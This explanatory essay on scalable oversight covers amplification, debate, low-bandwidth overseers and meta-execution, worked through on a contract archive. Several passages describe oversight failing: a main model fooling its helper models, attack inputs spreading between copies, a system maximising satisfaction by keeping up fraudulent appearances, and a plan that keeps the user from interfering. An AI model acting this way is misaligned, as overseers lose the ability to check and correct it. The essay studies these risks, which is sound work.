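# How limited human overseers can work with objects too large or opaque to inspect

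## What it means to oversee an object one cannot read

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can train and check AI systems whose work they cannot fully evaluate by themselves. Developers train many systems partly on human judgement. A person rates an answer, and training makes similar answers more or less likely. This works as long as the person can tell a good answer from a bad one, but it fails when they have to judge a document too long for anyone to read, or an internal state of a model that nobody would understand even after reading it.

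The *overseer* is the person, alone or with AI helpers, whose judgements train or check the system. Her *bandwidth* is how much information she takes in before giving one judgement. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) calls an overseer *low-bandwidth* if she accepts inputs only from a small, finite set and passes everything else along unread. The restriction is a security measure, since a text she never reads cannot mislead her.

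### Large objects and opaque objects

A *large object* has parts that a person can understand one by one, but too many of them to read. For example, an overseer responsible for a company's million-word archive of contracts might be able to read only 100 words before each judgement. She could understand any clause she saw, but she lacks the time to read them all and the memory to recall page 3 when she reaches page 3,000. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives more extreme cases, such as a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky or the whole internet.

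An *opaque object* is one that the overseer could not understand even with time to look at all of it. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained a small model on puzzles about graphs and similar structures. The model turns each fact (say, that an edge runs from one point to another) into a vector, a list of 512 numbers, and then computes with these vectors. A person could read all 512 numbers in a few minutes and still have no idea which edge they represent.

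Size and opacity call for different remedies. With a large object, the overseer can split the work: a hundred people reading a hundred contracts each will get through much of the archive. Splitting the vector doesn't help, because each of its 512 numbers is as meaningless to a person as the full list. The overseer needs to translate it using *encoders* and *decoders*, models that turn readable things into machine codes and back again. Translation doesn't help with the archive, which is already in plain English. In practice, the two problems overlap. A model that has processed the archive may hold it as thousands of vectors, and a faithful English rendering of one compact vector may run to many pages, so solving the opacity problem can create a size problem.

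### Amplification, distillation, HCH and debate

*Iterated amplification* is a training scheme in which a person, H, answers hard questions with the help of copies of a model, X. The model learns to give those answers on its own, and the cycle repeats. For each question, H thinks of a subquestion that would help, gets an answer from a copy of X, and repeats this several times before answering the original question. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for this combination of a person and several copies. At the start X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to answer those, and H can then rely on X for the easy pieces of slightly harder questions. X learns to answer these as well, and the process continues with still harder questions. Splitting a question into smaller ones whose answers settle it is called *decomposition*. It need not be efficient,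 because X can still learn from ten copies working together if they do 10% better than one copy alone.

*Distillation* is the learning step of the cycle. Because the combination of a person and many model copies is slow, the developer trains X to predict the combination's final answers directly. The subquestions are used only to produce training data, and the finished model may reach the same answers in a quite different way. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), an overview for newcomers, describes amplification as adding an amount *a* to the system's ability and distillation as losing an amount *d*, so a round is worth running only if *a* exceeds *d*.

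Christiano and colleagues tried the cycle on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model had to say where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. The question for 40 rounds can be decomposed into asking for the position after 20, then asking where 20 more rounds lead from there. The model learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training on correct answers. The researchers consulted the source of decompositions between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct examples. That source never saw a whole puzzle, so the experiment is a small, real case of supervising work on an object the overseer has not read in full. But the source was a hand-written program standing in for H, and the researchers say their results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

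*HCH*, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the imagined limit of this process. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they had access to the machine. Expanding the definition gives an enormous tree of people who delegate to one another. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that a model trained to imitate the amplified system would arrive at HCH only with unlimited data, model size and training time. Nobody expects to build HCH, but it is useful as an upper bound, because imitating the tree will not answer a question that the tree itself could not. Hubinger also raises the worry that some problems may need flashes of insight that no division of labour reproduces.

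In *debate*, two models compete in a zero-sum game before a judge who knows less than they do. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one said the most true and useful things. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge hears only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument, but if both players are strong, the line they chose is evidence about all the rest. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. If it does, the developer can skip the debate after training and use the model's opening answer.

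The size of the ability gap that such schemes can bridge is far from settled. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) analyses nested oversight, in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one that then supervises the next. In its numerical examples, the procedure succeeds less than 52% of the time when the final system is rated 400 Elo points above the first overseer, and the success rate falls further for wider gaps. In chess, where Elo ratings originated, a player with a 400-point advantage scores about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

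### Why approval runs out

These methods would be unnecessary if AI systems used only things that people can read. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes a system that takes whichever action it expects its overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. The appeal of this design is safety, since a careless overseer gets a lackadaisical system, while a carelessly specified goal might produce one that works against its users and hides the fact. However, the system takes an action only if it looks good to both the system and the overseer, so the weaker judge of the two limits the quality of the decision.

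The system that manages the contract archive might propose, as a single internal step, to store a particular vector as its record of a lease. The overseer cannot tell a good record from a bad one, so her rating is noise. She can forbid such records, which confines the system to notes in English, or accept them without evaluation, which leaves the system's memory unsupervised. When a system is trained on approval of its individual actions, the overseer can supervise its use of only those objects she can somehow evaluate.

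Forbidding compact codes is the safe choice, but it probably has large disadvantages. The codes save storage and computation and can express distinctions for which English has no short phrase, so a rival developer with no such rule will use them. Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, holds that a safe system must be *competitive*, meaning about as capable and as cheap as the same system built without the safety scheme, because otherwise commercial pressure favours the unsafe version.

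Arbital lists several ways to raise the limit on what an overseer can evaluate: she can think about one decision for far longer than would be worthwhile in practice, use assistants and computers, or have the current system advise her on judging its successor. In a comment printed in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Christiano goes further and assumes that the overseer will be a team of people and AI systems, since an unaided human "won't be able to understand what the AI is doing at all." On that view, the overseer normally evaluates indirectly.

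Training on approval has also moved beyond the thought experiments of the 2010s. On the podcast AXRP in 2025, David Lindner presented MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), in which the system optimises only its next step and an overseer who looks further ahead supplies the approval. Lindner said the method aims to prevent bad behaviour even when people fail to notice it.

### When checking the outcome is enough

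Often the overseer can ignore the intermediate objects and check only the result. If she asks the system to find a clause that lets the supplier cancel, she can read the clause it returns and judge whether it does so, without understanding the vectors the system used to find it. Similarly, a novice who could not judge a single move in a game of Go can still count the score at the end.

The research organisation Ought (2022) places machine-learning systems on a spectrum between these two kinds of supervision. *Outcome-based* systems learn from judgements of final results, while *process-based* systems are built from steps that people can understand and supervise. Ought gives the example of a business adviser. The outcome-based version is a neural network that learns to choose product launches and hires that look good in hindsight. The process-based version imitates decisions that look good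 to a human supervisor in foresight, after a thorough evaluation with AI tools.

Outcomes are useful for training when they arrive soon, are easy to inspect and are hard to fake. Long chains of operations undermine the first two conditions. For example, the archive system might read a contract in January, condense it into a code, merge that code with forty others in March, and use the result in November to advise on a dispute. If the advice is wrong, the overseer has a single verdict on thousands of operations, with no indication of which one lost the relevant sentence. Training needs many such verdicts, and each takes most of a year. Christiano and colleagues describe an even longer delay in public transit design, where information about a system's long-term health takes ten years to arrive.

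Rewarding something quicker to measure that usually accompanies the outcome undermines the third condition. The same paper warns that a system that maximises users' reported satisfaction may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances. Ought considers this the long-run reason to prefer supervising process. The argument has force, but process supervision can exclude good actions whose merit the overseer cannot see. Arbital concedes that a chess program, for example, should play such moves. Ought also describes an intermediate design in which people use their foresight to narrow the options, and a black-box predictor of long-term results picks among those that look about equally good. For the archive, a similar mixture seems the sensible default. Overseers would check the outcome wherever an operation ends in something short and readable, and use the laborious indirect methods only for the other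 steps.

### Answering questions about the archive, and changing it

An overseer may face two different tasks with a large object. In one, she wants a short answer about it. In the other, she wants a new object, such as a revised archive, which will be as unreadable as the original. Irving and colleagues make much the same distinction between questions too big to show a judge and answers too big to show, such as a 100-page summary of the effects of quantitative easing. In both cases, they let the debating models reveal small parts of the object.

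Producing an object is harder to supervise than answering a question, which a single passage is sometimes enough to answer. Suppose the company wants every 30-day notice period in its contracts extended to 60 days. The overseer must check that the system found every such period and left the remaining text alone. An error can be anywhere in a million words, including in contracts that never had a notice period.

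Two questions about the archive will serve as test cases. The local question is whether any clause lets the supplier cancel, and the global question is whether any two clauses conflict. If the average clause is 50 words long, the archive holds 20,000 clauses, and the overseer's 100 words have room for two. Reading at 200 words a minute, she could answer the local question unaided in about 83 hours, or two working weeks, which is far too slow for the thousands of judgements that training requires. The global question involves roughly 200 million pairs of clauses, and at half a minute per pair she would need 190 years without sleep.

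For either question, a "yes" is easy to confirm, because the system can point to the clause or the pair and the overseer can read it. A "no" is harder to confirm because it is a claim about everything she has not read. Even the local question can depend on text elsewhere. A clause may provide that "either party may terminate under Schedule 4", while the definition of "party" is in one document and Schedule 4 is in another, so a reader who sees only her own 100 words cannot tell whether she has found the answer.

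## Choosing how much the overseer is allowed to see

Before dividing up the contract archive, someone has to decide how much of it to show a person at once. Saunders distinguishes two designs. A *high-bandwidth* overseer receives an input in ordinary language and has between 15 minutes and a day to work on it. She reads as much as she can in that time, and she reads the results of any work she delegates. The main requirement is that she tries to be helpful. A *low-bandwidth* overseer may read only a limited amount, and the limit covers the answers to her subquestions as well as the original question. She handles everything else through *pointers*, references that let her pass something on or ask about it without reading it.

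The high-bandwidth design is easier to picture, and developers could try some version of it today. The main uncertainty is whether people can split hard tasks competently. Saunders's test case is a problem from a mathematics textbook, given to a group in which nobody understands the material and each person has only 15 minutes with the book. The low-bandwidth design makes splitting tasks even harder, because each person sees much less than they could in 15 minutes with a book, but security is the reason to consider it anyway.

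### Inputs that corrupt the overseer

Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* calls an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with the person it is talking to by being honest, volunteering helpful information and following instructions. An *attack* is a sequence of messages that makes such an agent stop cooperating. It might be a misleading philosophical argument, blackmail, or odd text that disrupts human thinking the way subtly altered pictures fool image classifiers.

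In amplification, the copies read one another's answers, so a corrupted copy can include the attack in its reply to another copy that is just as vulnerable. A bigger tree also has more copies that could encounter a corrupting input. If each copy independently had a one-in-a-million chance of encountering one, a tree of a million copies would contain at least one corrupted copy about 63% of the time.

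Extra copies help against lapses that strike at random. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group is very unlikely to contain more than one member in that state, so it can be more reliable than any of its members. But an argument that persuades one copy will persuade ten, so a vote among them gives no protection against it. *Security amplification* is the problem of combining many corrigible agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

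To show how a narrow view could help, Christiano imagines a person who fails whenever she sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". As a high-bandwidth overseer, she fails if she reads a letter containing the phrase. In a low-bandwidth system, one copy of her sees a single word, another sees a different word, and a third knows only that the sentence denies that somebody is doing something. Together they can work out what the sentence means, although none of them has read it. Nobody needs to know in advance that the phrase is dangerous, which matters if the attacker is cleverer than the defenders. A copy might still come across the phrase by chance, so Christiano would have the copies vary their wording at random to make this hard for an attacker to arrange. The person must still be fairly robust to begin with, because the method could do little for her if she failed at the words "one more".

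The general version of this idea depends on a measure of question complexity. Suppose the simplest attack on one person has complexity kᴬ, and the group can split questions down to some lower complexity k⁰. The group then breaks any question complex enough to contain an attack into pieces too simple to contain one, so the simplest attack on the group is more complex than the simplest attack on a member. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack, and after enough rounds no feasible attack would remain.

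To define complexity, Christiano imagines picking questions at random by a mixture of strategies, such as writing a random string or asking about an event in his life. If µ(Q) is the probability that the mixture produces question Q, then its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that turns up once in 2²⁷ draws has a complexity of 27 bits. Half of the time, the mixture first produces some other question and then picks one of the N subquestions that arise in answering it. A subquestion Q′ that could arise from many parent questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on therefore has a probability of at least

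µ(Q′) ≥ [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …] / 2N.

So Q′ is simpler than the question it actually came from if that question contributes less than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets. With 16 subquestions per question, the threshold is 1/32, so a subquestion has to discard about 5 bits of information about its parent. "When did this happen?" passes easily because it could come from a great many questions. A subquestion that quotes an entire unusual clause would probably fail, since anyone reading it could guess the original question. Christiano is sure that this isn't the right definition and expects a better one, so the derivation shows the kind of argument he wants but does not yet prove that the method is secure.

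Even a perfect limit on what the overseer sees would protect only people. A helper model that reads the archive for her is still exposed to everything she avoids. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that most alignment proposals use helper models to train or check the main model, and predicts that the main model will be able to exploit them. It rates the risk as high for scalable oversight methods such as debate, where the main model has a strong incentive to fool its helpers, and low to medium for plain imitation learning.

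### How small is small enough?

Christiano guesses how much complexity is safe for a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher whom colleagues have briefed on every danger they can think of. He feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) not containing an attack on such a person, and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He doesn't know where in between the attacks would begin.

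The lower figure, 10⁸, has the advantage that people could test that many questions. Someone who tries a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week gets through about 200,000 in a year, so ten people would get through two million. Christiano suspects that with a little deliberate selection they would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as by random sampling. Their year's work would then equal testing between 20 million and two billion random questions, a range that includes 10⁸. Even at the highest of these rates, they would need 5 × 10²⁰ years to cover 10³⁰.

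Saunders gives several equivalents to show how little the overseer would see:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possibilities (27 bits) | 10³⁰ possibilities (100 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in an arbitrary 16-shade grey image | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary words from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |

The figures for typical English look generous. They imply about 2.6 bits per word, but the common estimate of roughly one bit per letter gives about 5 bits per word, and so a range of 5 to 20 words. On either estimate, the overseer who reads 100 words of the archive is not low-bandwidth in Christiano's sense. At 5 bits per word, those 100 words could be any of about 10¹⁵⁰ different texts. Even a single 50-word clause exceeds the higher limit. A low-bandwidth overseer might see "either party may terminate" and a pointer to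 the rest.

Saunders treats the two numbers as sizes for the set of permitted inputs, but Christiano was counting random draws. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 10⁸ questions can each have a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more. The questions that are simple enough by Christiano's measure therefore fit into a set of the size Saunders describes. But a set of 10⁸ inputs could also consist entirely of manipulative sentences, so the safety comes from using common, simple questions and testing them, not from the set's small size.

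### Replacing the person with a lookup table

If an overseer can receive only 10⁸ different inputs, someone could show her each one, record her responses and use the record as a lookup table in her place. At 30 seconds per input, this would take between 400 and 500 working years, which would be expensive, but a large company could afford it. If her responses vary, the table can hold several for each input. The table can replace her exactly as long as she doesn't remember earlier inputs, because remembering them would in effect make each new input much larger. Saunders concludes that if an amplified lookup table couldn't do a task, a low-bandwidth overseer couldn't do it either.

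A computer's processor has a fixed response to each of a modest number of instructions, yet long sequences of those instructions can carry out any computation. In the same way, an overseer's table of fixed responses may support complex reasoning even though a table doesn't think. One entry might be the question "Does [A] let [B] cancel?", where A and B are pointers, and the recorded response could be to split A into clauses and ask the same question about each. This entry works for an archive of any size, since nobody has to look at what either pointer refers to. Another entry would cover the form "either party may [C]", with the response of checking whether C means cancelling and whether B is a party.

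Christiano calls a set of simple questions like this a "core" for reasoning. He hopes that a small core can be *universal*, meaning that enough copies of an overseer who knows only the core could become arbitrarily capable. There is some reason to think a universal core exists, because if people as a group are universal, then all the questions a person could put into words in a lifetime would form one. It is much harder to find a core small enough to test for attacks, and nobody has shown one.

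The lookup-table argument rules out relying on the overseer's general good sense. A person who sees a whole case can notice that something is off without being able to say why, but a table of short phrases can't contain that reaction. Saunders therefore thinks it is misleading to describe the low-bandwidth scheme as AI learning to reason from humans. Humans would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would then learn that explicit reasoning. The argument that iterated amplification is plausible because sensible people are in charge at every step applies only to the high-bandwidth version.

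Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has questioned Christiano closely about the scheme, asked him why anyone would then use a person instead of writing the algorithm directly. Christiano answered that even on small inputs, people can do far more than hand-written code. More importantly, he said, amplification could make practical an algorithm that would be hopelessly slow if a computer ran it directly. Saunders added that having someone explain a word in a given phrase takes much less effort than writing a dictionary. Christiano thinks that if amplification works, there is about a 50% chance that its core will be explicit and understood by people, and about a 50% chance that it will be messy and learned from humans.

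### Knowledge that needs the whole sentence

Dai's main objection uses translation as an example. A bilingual person has learned a skill from reading many sentences in both languages, but she can't put it into words. She can use it only by reading a sentence and noticing which translation comes to mind. If each copy of her sees only two words, no copy can use the skill, and passing messages between the copies doesn't restore it.

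Christiano proposes dividing translation tasks even when this makes the translations worse. In the extreme case, the system knows no French and can only recommend a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", which can respond to only the billion most common queries. In his view, the loss is tolerable if many such overseers together can still learn to use outside sources, including human translators. The system could then condense what it learns from those sources into a stored state as rich as what an ordinary model would have learned.

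Dai suspects that the loss extends beyond translation. Understanding a request and being helpful in the right way also depend on tacit knowledge. People with a shallow grasp of a language, for example, often fail to notice that a sentence is ambiguous. When Dai tries to be corrigible, he finds that he builds a picture of the user from everything he knows about people, uses it to interpret the request, and then weighs the request against the user's values and the need to keep the user in control. He can't fully explain how he does any of this. An overseer who learned only what is preserved when the work is divided would be excessively literal.

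The original dilemma returns when the system uses outside sources. If it consults a human translator in large chunks, it may corrupt her and then learn from her. If it consults her in small chunks, it loses the skill it needs from her. Christiano likewise describes using outside information as a trade-off between benefits and risks. He claims only that his approach may separate this problem from that of training the agent. That would be useful progress, but Dai's objection would still apply to any skill that the system has to obtain from people.

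### Reducing a picture to one pixel

Christiano's most concrete answer concerns vision, which seems at least as tacit as translation. He played three rounds of a game, inspired by Geoffrey Irving's work on debate, in which two players try to convince a judge about the contents of an image the judge can't see. One player says the image shows a cat because it has pointy ears. If the other disagrees, the first player supports the claim with a simpler one, for example that two lines meeting at 60 degrees roughly separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may then look at. Christiano believes the honest player can win quite easily. OpenAI also ran a small experiment with a machine as the judge, and *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* describes an improved version.

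Christiano thinks the game shows that a tree of claims connects "it's a cat" to individual pixels, and that amplification could follow the tree in reverse. Some copies would establish facts about pixels, others would use these facts to identify edges, and others would use the edges to identify ears, without any copy seeing the whole cat.

The game is good evidence that a low-bandwidth system could recognise things whose distinguishing features people can describe, which includes much of what a lawyer does with a contract. But Dai points out that people can reliably tell apart photographs of two similar-looking people without being able to explain how. An honest player who knows which person a photograph shows has no describable feature, like a cat's pointy ears, to offer the judge. The players may also have given the judge more help than the rules suggest. Someone who played a cat-or-dog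 version reported that most of the information reached the judge through boxes drawn around the ears, eyes and nose, which together formed a rough sketch of the animal.

Defending a known answer in the game is also easier than finding one. An honest player sees the whole picture, knows the answer, and has to defend only the claim that the opponent attacks. If each claim rests on ten others, through six levels, the dispute follows one path of six steps. An amplified system that starts with no answer may have to consider all million pixels at the bottom, and it has to find useful intermediate claims when no one can see which ones are relevant. Trained models could do parts of this work, but three informal games don't show how well. Christiano's reply therefore answers the suspicion that perception can't be divided at all, but it doesn't show how to recover the tacit skills in Dai's examples.

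### Splitting a question without losing control

A competent decomposition can also go wrong. Saunders takes an example from Christiano's post, in which the question "What action does the user want me to take?" seems to divide naturally into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" Both subquestions are reasonable, and every copy may answer honestly, but answering the second means optimising as hard as possible for an approximate description of the user's values. Where the description is wrong, the system will pursue the error, and if the user would object, keeping the user from interfering may also score well by that description.

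Suppose the company asks the archive system to tidy up its notice periods. One copy, asked only what the company values, answers that the company wants to avoid losing suppliers at short notice. Another copy, which sees only this answer and a pointer to the contracts, concludes that the best revision would remove every supplier's right to cancel. Neither copy has misbehaved, but nobody at the company wanted this. A high-bandwidth overseer who read the original request and the proposed change together would probably notice the problem, but in a low-bandwidth system possibly no one sees both.

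Christiano suggests changing the second question to ask what the system should do, given that this is the best guess about the user's values. This wording leaves room for the copy to find out more and to remember that the values are supposed to be the user's own. The copy might then propose 60-day notice periods and ask the company about the cancellation rights. Christiano also wants each copy to recognise and reject plans that include steps such as preventing a meddlesome human from stopping the system. He is not certain that people can maintain this caution through an entire tree of questions. Good sense won't be enough, because the overseer needs to understand which kinds of optimisation cause the trouble. He says he is optimistic mainly because he expects theoretical progress on that question.

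The group also has to be corrigible, and its behaviour can differ from that of its members. Christiano warns that patterns spreading through the group could come to act like agents with their own goals. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* lists corrigibility among the properties that a group may lack even when every member has it. It also cites an incident, GTG-1002, in which the operators deliberately divided harmful tasks among several AI agents and Anthropic's monitoring failed. The incident shows that dividing a task can hide its purpose from anyone who checks only the parts, though it was a case of misuse rather than a failure of amplification.

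### Whether a narrow view can compete

In a later discussion with Dai, Hubinger wrote that a low-bandwidth overseer "seems unlikely to be competitive", but he gave no detailed argument there. He preferred to handle strange and manipulative inputs with a variant of HCH that filters them. He expected the person to matter mainly at the start, before the model has learned to split questions properly and can consult copies of itself. Dai asked whether anyone had written up the case against the low-bandwidth design, and recalled that Christiano had most recently given the two designs even odds.

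Dai's exchange with Christiano contains a better reason for doubt. Distillation has to teach a model the pieces of a task as well as the whole, and Christiano acknowledges that learning all the pieces must not be much harder than learning the task directly. Dai thought translation would violate this condition, because models had learned to translate from pairs of sentences well before they could reason about grammar and meaning. That example is weaker now that language models can discuss grammar and idiom fluently. His other example, predicting a property of a molecule, still holds. An ordinary model can learn to do this from measurements, but an overseer who splits the problem into explicit steps may end up simulating quantum mechanics by hand. Christiano replied that amplification could sometimes adopt an opaque rule that predicts well, but someone would then have to show separately that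 the rule is safe.

High-bandwidth oversight still faces these difficulties, but in a milder form. Saunders notes that if it fails, the low-bandwidth version will fail too, and that if it succeeds, people may be able to divide its steps further. He also thinks it might serve as a stopgap, for limited tasks and a limited time. For the archive, a reasonable starting point would be to let the overseer read the company's own templates freely and to limit how much she sees of documents drafted by outsiders, since those are the most likely to contain a planted attack.

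## Turning a large object into a tree of small parts

An overseer who can see only a small part of the archive at a time needs a way to pass most of it to others without reading it. Christiano's procedure for this is *meta-execution*. Each participant answers some version of the question "What should happen next?" without deciding anything about the archive as a whole, and a simple program carries out the answers. Christiano also published an implementation in which anyone can act as a participant by typing commands.

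### Messages and the four operations

The basic unit is a *message*, a short text that can contain pointers to other messages or to agents. An *agent* is one copy of the overseer, or of a model that stands in for her. Because the messages it points to can also contain pointers, a tree of short messages can represent an object of any size. The top message for the archive might read "an archive with parts [1] to [10]". Each pointer leads to a message with ten more pointers, and so on down to the leaves, which are four steps below the top and each contain 100 words of contract text.

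At first, an agent sees one message but nothing that the message points to. It can then *look* by following a pointer and reading the message there, *spawn* a new agent and receive a pointer to it, or *ask* by sending a message to an agent and reading the reply. It can also *reply*, which sends an answer to whoever asked the question and ends its own work.

Suppose the first agent receives the question "Does [archive] let the supplier cancel?" It finds ten pointers in the archive's top message, spawns ten agents and asks each one the same question about a different part. Those agents do the same with their own parts. At the bottom, an agent reads 100 words and replies "no" or "yes, in [clause]". Each agent above passes any "yes" up with its pointer, and replies "no" only if all ten answers it received were "no".

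Agents can also build new messages out of old ones. An agent that asks "Does (the contract [A] as amended by [B]) let [C] cancel?" creates a separate message for the part in parentheses. The recipient sees only "Does [1] let [2] cancel?" and can follow the pointer [1] if it needs to know about the amendment. A limit on what each agent sees, which Christiano wants for security, therefore has to count what the agent reads by following pointers as well as the first message. Otherwise an agent could follow one pointer after another until it had read the whole contract.

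### Why nothing changes once written

In meta-execution, nobody can alter a message. An agent that asks for a sorted version of a list receives a pointer to a new list, and the old pointer still leads to the unsorted one. Agents can't be altered either. When agent A answers a question, this creates a second agent, A′, who remembers the exchange. Anyone with a pointer to A can still ask it a new question, and will find it unchanged, with no memory of the exchange. Programmers call this style *functional*, and Christiano compares the scheme to the programming language Lisp.

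He prefers it because it reduces what the agents have to know. In a program that overwrites its data, every part of memory comes with unwritten expectations about who may change it and when. One copy might be correcting the notice periods in a contract while another is checking the same contract for cancellation rights. Programmers work out rules for this separately for each program, but the agents in meta-execution would need to know, from the start, a single set of rules that suited every task. If the data never changes, an agent only has to give an accurate and helpful reply to the question it received.

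Christiano concedes that many other designs look equally good at first sight, but he knows of none that requires so little of the agents. The argument seems strongest for supervision, because an overseer can judge a reply from the question and the messages it points to, without finding out what the other agents were doing.

Fixed messages also let a system reuse its earlier answers. Wei Dai asked Christiano to show how meta-execution would find the meaning of a 20-word sentence about undisciplined children. In Christiano's sketch, agents divide the sentence in two at every possible point, ask what each part could mean, and then ask which combinations of meanings are plausible. They interpret each part by dividing it again. If they start afresh each time a phrase comes up, they ask more than a billion (3¹⁹) questions about phrases. But the sentence contains only 210 different unbroken phrases,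 so if the system saves its answers, the agents need to ask about each phrase only once.

Dai had chosen the sentence because it also had a less obvious reading. Christiano wasn't sure the procedure would find this reading without searching a very large database of similar usage or testing nearby meanings one by one. Splitting a sentence by its grammar makes the work manageable, but it may miss an interpretation that none of the agents thought to propose.

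### Reading out an answer

The tree returns a message that may describe the answer indirectly, for example as "the number of [clause], followed by the name of [contract]". An ordinary program can't act on that, so it asks further questions until the replies are too simple to misread. It first asks what string of characters the system should output, then asks for the string's first character and for the rest of the string. For each character, it finds the numerical code by asking whether the number is zero, whether it is even or odd, and so on. Each line of questioning ends in a "yes" or a "no", and if the program gets any other reply at that point, it asks again.

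This is slow but practical for short answers. A standard character code uses seven binary digits, so a 20-character reference takes at least 140 yes/no answers. A revised archive of a million words, or about six million characters, would take at least 42 million. Christiano avoids this by asking separately what *state* the system should end up in, meaning what it should remember for next time. The state is a message, so the program stores it without reading it out. A revised archive can be part of the state, and only the short report about it has to be read out through yes/no questions.

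### A budget that agents pass on

An agent could also keep asking questions forever, or delegate to agents that do. Christiano therefore gives the first agent a budget of, for example, 10⁹ operations. Each look and each message sent uses one operation. An agent that asks a question must transfer part of its budget to the recipient, which uses some of it and returns the rest with the answer. An agent that runs out must reply at once, but it may say that it ran out and explain why it needs more.

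To answer the question about the supplier, the first agent needs 22,221 operations. It uses one to look at the top message and ten to question ten agents, and it gives each of them 2,221. Those agents do the same, giving 221 to each agent they question. The next agents give 21, and the agents just above the leaves give one, which is used to read a leaf. Since agents can transfer only operations they hold, the total can't exceed the first agent's budget, however badly they delegate. The agents must treat "I ran out" differently from "no", or a tight budget will make the archive appear to contain no cancellation clauses.

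### Counting the calls for the two questions

The tree for the archive has one message at the top, then 10, 100 and 1,000 messages, and finally 10,000 leaves. If one agent handles each message, the local question takes 11,111 calls. At 30 seconds per call, people would need about 93 hours, slightly more than the 83 hours one person would need to read everything. The advantage is that no agent reads more than about 100 words, and all the agents at one level can work at the same time. Once a model can replace the person, making thousands of calls for a single judgement may be practical.

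The figure is correct only if agents can judge each leaf without seeing the rest of the text, but some clauses depend on schedules or definitions elsewhere. If one leaf in ten raises two questions about such text, and one agent can answer each question using a table of contents, the total rises to about 13,000. The tree should also split the text at clause boundaries, since a cut every 100 words would leave many agents with half a clause. If a single agent overlooks a cancellation clause, the final answer can be a mistaken "no".

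The global question, whether any two clauses conflict, takes much more work to answer. There are 49,995,000 pairs of leaves. Each pair has 200 words, so an overseer who can read only 100 at a time would have to compare the leaves clause by clause, which takes the same 200 million comparisons that an unaided reader would need.

An index makes the comparisons manageable. In a first pass, 10,000 calls each label one leaf with its subject, such as payment, delivery or insurance. The agents then compare only leaves on the same subject. If there are 200 subjects with 50 leaves each, that is 1,225 pairs per subject and 245,000 in total, about one two-hundredth of the original number.

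However, the index will miss conflicts between clauses on different subjects. A delivery clause might require the company to keep goods in a warehouse where an insurance clause forbids it to store them. Filing every leaf under two subjects would catch some of these conflicts but raise the number of pairs to about 990,000. In either case, a "no" depends on the quality of the index as well as on the comparisons. The overseer is answering a smaller question in place of one too big to answer, and is relying on the claim that the smaller one is enough.

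### Changing the archive

Messages never change, so an edit produces a new tree. An agent that changes one leaf must also replace every message on the path from that leaf to the top, because each one points to the message below it. The new tree therefore has five new messages and shares the other 11,106 with the old one. If the company extends 300 notice periods in 300 different leaves, the new tree has at most 711 new messages and reuses at least 10,400.

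This makes it easy to check that the system left the remaining text alone. Agents compare the old and new trees from the top down. Wherever both contain the same pointer, everything below it is the same, so they can skip that branch. This leaves the 300 changed leaves, where agents need to read only the old and new versions of the changed sentences. Shared pointers don't show that the system found every notice period, though, so agents must still search the 9,700 unchanged leaves, as for the local question.

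### Checking that the store returns the same text

This depends on each pointer leading to the same text every time. Suppose the computer that holds the archive shows one version of a lease to the agent checking for cancellation rights and another to the agent checking for conflicts. Neither agent would notice, because each sees only one version. Blum, Evans, Gemmell, Kannan and Naor introduced this kind of problem as *memory checking* in 1991. *How Efficient can Memory Checking be?*, by Dwork, Naor and colleagues, describes a user who keeps a large database on a server she doesn't trust and has only a small private memory. A checker between the two must return whatever she last stored or report a fault, with only a small chance of giving a wrong answer.

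The usual solution uses *hashes*, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from texts. Common hash functions produce 32 bytes for a text of any length, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. To build a *hash tree* for the archive, a program computes the hash of each leaf, then a hash of each group of ten hashes, and so on until one top hash remains. This takes 11,111 hashes, or about 356 kilobytes, which can stay on the untrusted computer. The overseer's own program keeps only the top hash. Clarke, Suh and colleagues (2005) write in *Towards Constant Bandwidth Overhead Integrity Checking of Untrusted Data* that a "small fixed-sized trusted state" is enough to check data of any size.

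When an agent wants a leaf, the untrusted computer sends the text and the nine neighbouring hashes at each of four levels, 36 in all. The overseer's program computes five hashes, one for the leaf and one for each message above it, and compares the last with the top hash it has kept. If a single word of the leaf has changed, the two hashes won't match. A tree with two branches at each node would need 14 neighbouring hashes and 15 computations.

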